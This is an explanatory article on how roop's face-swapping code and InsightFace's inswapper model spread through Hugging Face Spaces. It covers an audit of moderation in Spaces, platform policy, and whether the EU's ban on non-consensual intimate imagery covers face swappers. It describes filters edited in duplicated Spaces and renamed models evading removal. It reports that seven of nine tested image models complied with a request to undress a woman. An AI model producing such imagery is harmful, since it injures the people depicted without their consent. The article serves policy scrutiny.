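Roop's code cannot swap faces without inswapper_128.onnx, the file of model weights that InsightFace trained. s0md3v had given everyone permission to copy the code, but InsightFace had never done so for its model and could object to copies. Many copies of the model stayed online anyway, several of them on Hugging Face. Hugging Face also runs apps on its own servers, and some of these contain roop's code, so people can swap faces without installing anything.

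### Who controls the weights

InsightFace first shared inswapper through a Google Drive link in the instructions for its software library. It no longer maintains that release. At the top of the instructions, InsightFace now directs people to its face-swapping product, Picsi.Ai, for higher resolution. It left the steps for downloading the old model underneath.

Hugging Face disabled one user's upload of inswapper at the request of the model's author. It also cited the lack of a licence in InsightFace's repository for redistributing the weights, and did not mention deepfakes or consent. The missing licence is a problem for every copy that InsightFace hasn't authorised, but others stayed up. One of them, ezioruan's, was last updated on 5 July 2023, less than six weeks after roop's release. The installation instructions for hacksider's Deep-Live-Cam link to another.

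InsightFace had better models that it never released. FaceFusion's FAQ attributes this to "ethical considerations" on InsightFace's part, but that explanation is second-hand, and InsightFace also had a commercial reason. On its *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing* page, the company sells commercial rights to inswapper and access to closed models of "significantly higher fidelity". A free high-resolution model would have competed with the closed models.

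InsightFace would not sell better face swaps if it objected to realistic ones as such. It could answer that it knows its customers and can cut them off, which it can't do to a stranger with a downloaded file. That is a fair point about Picsi.Ai and the company's paid online service, but a weaker one about the small models it licenses for use inside other companies' phone apps. Both motives favoured keeping the better models private, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more. It kept the free tools at 128 pixels, although FaceFusion's developers added a "pixel boost" option to work around the limit.

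Licensing had a clearer effect on businesses. RunDiffusion, which rents out computers set up for image generation, stopped hosting inswapper and downloading it automatically for customers, citing "licensing and commercial use restrictions". Customers can still use the model if they find the file themselves and upload it to the right folder ("models/roop" for roop and ReActor). RunDiffusion wipes the storage of pay-as-you-go customers every 72 hours, so they may have to upload it repeatedly. This is inconvenient but doesn't prevent anyone from using the model, whether for a comedy sketch or for pornography of a classmate.

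### Face swapping in a browser

A Space is a small web app that Hugging Face hosts. Its owner uploads the code and a list of the libraries it needs, and Hugging Face builds the app and runs it on a server as a web page. In a face-swapping Space, a visitor uploads a source photo and a target and waits for the result. The visitor doesn't need to have a graphics card, know Python or find the model's weights.

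Any user can duplicate a public Space with a menu command. Hugging Face then copies the files to that user's account, where the user can run and change them, and adds a "Duplicated from" label. This works like a fork on GitHub, except that the copy is also a running program.

Two file listings show roop spreading this way. mr2along's *swap* has a "roop" folder containing roop's face analyser, user interface and main program, and is labelled as a copy of another user's Space, talhaty/Faceswapper. enotkrutoy's *face-swap* also has a roop folder and was copied from a third user's Space. s0md3v played no part in this copying. If Hugging Face removed one of the originals, the duplicate would remain in someone else's account.

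Both owners later edited the file that contains roop's nudity filter. The edits may have been simple repairs, but they show that the owner of a duplicate has the same control over the filter as someone who forks the code.

When their files were listed, mr2along's Space was paused, so only the owner could restart it, and enotkrutoy's was asleep after going unused for a while and would restart for the next visitor. ezioruan, who also hosted a copy of the weights, had a running Space named "Roop". A handful of listings can't show how many such Spaces exist or how many people use them.

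A Space needs the weights just as a desktop copy of roop does. Hugging Face's notice on the disabled inswapper upload still listed one Space that used it. Unless that Space had saved the file, its owner would have had to switch to one of several other copies.

Hosting gives Space owners and Hugging Face some control that s0md3v never had. A Space runs on Hugging Face's servers rather than the user's computer, so its owner can build in a filter that visitors can't remove, and Hugging Face can shut the Space down.

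### The AI Forensics audit

AI Forensics, a European group that investigates technology platforms, examined how often the owners of Spaces use that control. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests of general image generators and editors, most of which redraw a picture according to a written request. The tests did not include roop.

In the first test, on 25 June 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. They had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video and look for moderation. The model found a check on the output in 3% of these Spaces and a check on the user's text or pictures in none. The sample contained nearly 500 Spaces, according to a later letter from a US senator, so about 15 had any check.

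The original roop's nudity filter was s0md3v's only safeguard in 2023. It was weak, but by this measure it went further than the safeguards in almost all of the popular Spaces three years later.

In their second test, Bouchaud and Semenzin looked at whether the models themselves would refuse to produce nudity, which would make the missing checks matter little. They gave each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces a single plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied.

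In the third test, the researchers put up decoy image-editing Spaces, which they did not present as sexual. The Spaces recorded what visitors asked for and returned an error message every time, so they never generated a picture. In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Another AI model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand.

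| Type of submission | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Sexual, and meant to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual ones | 655 |
| Sexual, and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual ones | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable individual, such as a celebrity | 3.6% of all | 39 |

Women made up 95% of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise. Most were not famous, though Bouchaud and Semenzin say it is unclear how many were real rather than AI-generated. They also couldn't know whether the real people had consented, but it is hard to believe that most had.

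Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual content would presumably attract more such requests. That is reasonable for those Spaces but not for image editors in general. People who want to remove a background can use many well-known services, but people those services have refused have to look elsewhere and may try every new Space that appears. Visitors who got an error message may also have reworded their request and tried again, and the researchers would have counted each new wording. An established Space with a good reputation could have a lower share of sexual requests.

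These figures are even weaker evidence about roop, because a user can't ask roop to undress anyone and, to make sexual content, has to supply a target that is already sexual. But the audit shows that Hugging Face mostly leaves moderation to the owners of Spaces and that very few of them do any.

### Hugging Face's policy and its response

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors, but it has enforced these rules inconsistently. When the news site Transformer, which published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, sent the company links to models designed to make non-consensual sexual images, Hugging Face removed only some of them.

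In 2025 users also moved models banned from another site to Hugging Face. That May, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would remove models of real people. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000. Users organised on a chat server to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. Most of those 404 Media found depicted female celebrities. Hugging Face did not respond to its questions.

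The uploaders gave these models bland names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. A separate website matched each deleted model to its new address, by name or by hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and identical files have the same hash. Hugging Face could also use hashes to find exact copies of files it has already removed, including inswapper. But even a slight change to a file, such as storing its numbers less precisely, changes its hash.

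Each Civitai model reproduced one person, so a site could remove the models of people who hadn't consented. With inswapper, the user supplies the person's photo when running the model, so there is no file specific to that person for a site to remove.

On 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its audit, Margaret Wood Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Hassan is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Such a letter can embarrass a company but can't compel it to answer. Hassan alone signed it, and the committee's chairman and vice chairman only received copies.

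Hassan asked how Hugging Face reviews a tool before the public can use it, how many Spaces it had removed and how a victim can report one. Hassan also asked how responsibility is divided among Hugging Face, the operator of a Space, the developer of the model and any other service provider, and requested all answers by 20 August. That division is unusually complicated for a duplicated roop Space, because s0md3v's code, InsightFace's model, a stranger's edits and Hugging Face's server all contribute to one picture.

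According to the letter, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged to WIRED magazine that there was a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools, and said it was working on the problem. The company also said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

On 5 August, AI Forensics updated the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) to describe a prototype that tests whether an app can produce NCII. The group had run it on Hugging Face's Spaces and automatically found some that could. This suggests an approach that needs fewer checks, though it doesn't refute the company, which was talking about checking every request and every picture. Hugging Face could test each app when it appears and after each change. For a face swapper, the test could use an invented face and a synthetic nude target, and the app would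 pass if it refused.

### Whether the EU ban covers face swappers

An EU ban on AI systems that make NCII took effect on 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent.

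Providers, the people or companies that develop a system and release it, break the rule in two cases:

- they intend the system to make such material;
- the system foreseeably and repeatedly makes it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Using a system is illegal only if the user's purpose is to make such material. But the AI Act's general definitions, which the amendment does not change, exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law is therefore the main law that applies to a private individual who makes a sexual deepfake of a neighbour.

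The wording of the ban fits face swaps poorly. If someone puts a colleague's face on a performer in a pornographic clip, the clip already shows a naked body and the swap changes only the face. Under an exception in the regulation, a system does not "manipulate" material if it neither exposes more of any intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity. In the recitals, the explanatory part of the text, the legislators also describe the ban as limited to cases where the system increases nudity or explicitness. The maker of a face swapper could argue that the swap does none of these things.

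The ban probably applies. The exception covers only manipulating material, while the ban also covers generating it, and no video of the colleague in a sexual act existed before the swap. The examples in the recitals of what the exception allows are minor edits, such as a new background, more contrast or an added heading. Under the recitals, a depiction can also be realistic even if it doesn't fully match the person's appearance, so it shouldn't matter that the body belongs to the performer. The ban is too new for a court to have decided the point. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the final version could clarify it.

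If the ban applies to face swaps, whether a general face swapper is legal depends largely on its safeguards. s0md3v presented roop as a tool for artists, so the first case doesn't fit it. An unfiltered fork would probably fall under the second, since sexual swaps are an obvious use and nothing prevents them. Roop with its filter is less clear, because editing the filter out of the code may or may not count as a "significant technical modification". The law also requires providers to correct reported misuse, and an abandoned project has nobody to do that. The recitals soften this requirement by taking into account how a system was released, with open-source releases as the example.

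The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from its list of prohibited practices, which includes this ban. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. Responsibility would then fall on whoever published the unfiltered version, not on the original developer.

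Hobbyists may be exempt for a different reason. The AI Act counts a product as placed on the market only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, though the product itself can be free. A person who posts code with no business behind it can argue that the rule doesn't apply. Ruhs, who charges for FaceFusion's installers, would find that harder to argue, but FaceFusion blocks sexual material anyway.

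The ban is harder to apply to the weights because it covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Inswapper_128.onnx on a download page is just a model. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) had recommended in October that the rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that hosts, app stores and payment providers be required to check what they support.

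The ban does not name hosts as a separate group. In the recitals, the legislators expect more from providers who keep control of a system "through a platform or a web interface", which fits the owner of a Space quite well. Hugging Face runs the Space but usually didn't develop the system, so it is not clearly the provider. The Commission has separate powers over online platforms under the Digital Services Act. It used them on the ban's first day to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudifying apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, and the list does not include Hugging Face.

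National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and victims can also complain or go to court. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that most of the biggest nudifying sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the first day, though that is far too soon to judge enforcement. Owners of duplicated Spaces may be harder to fine than those well-known sites, which have millions of visitors from the EU, because an authority might have only a username to start from.
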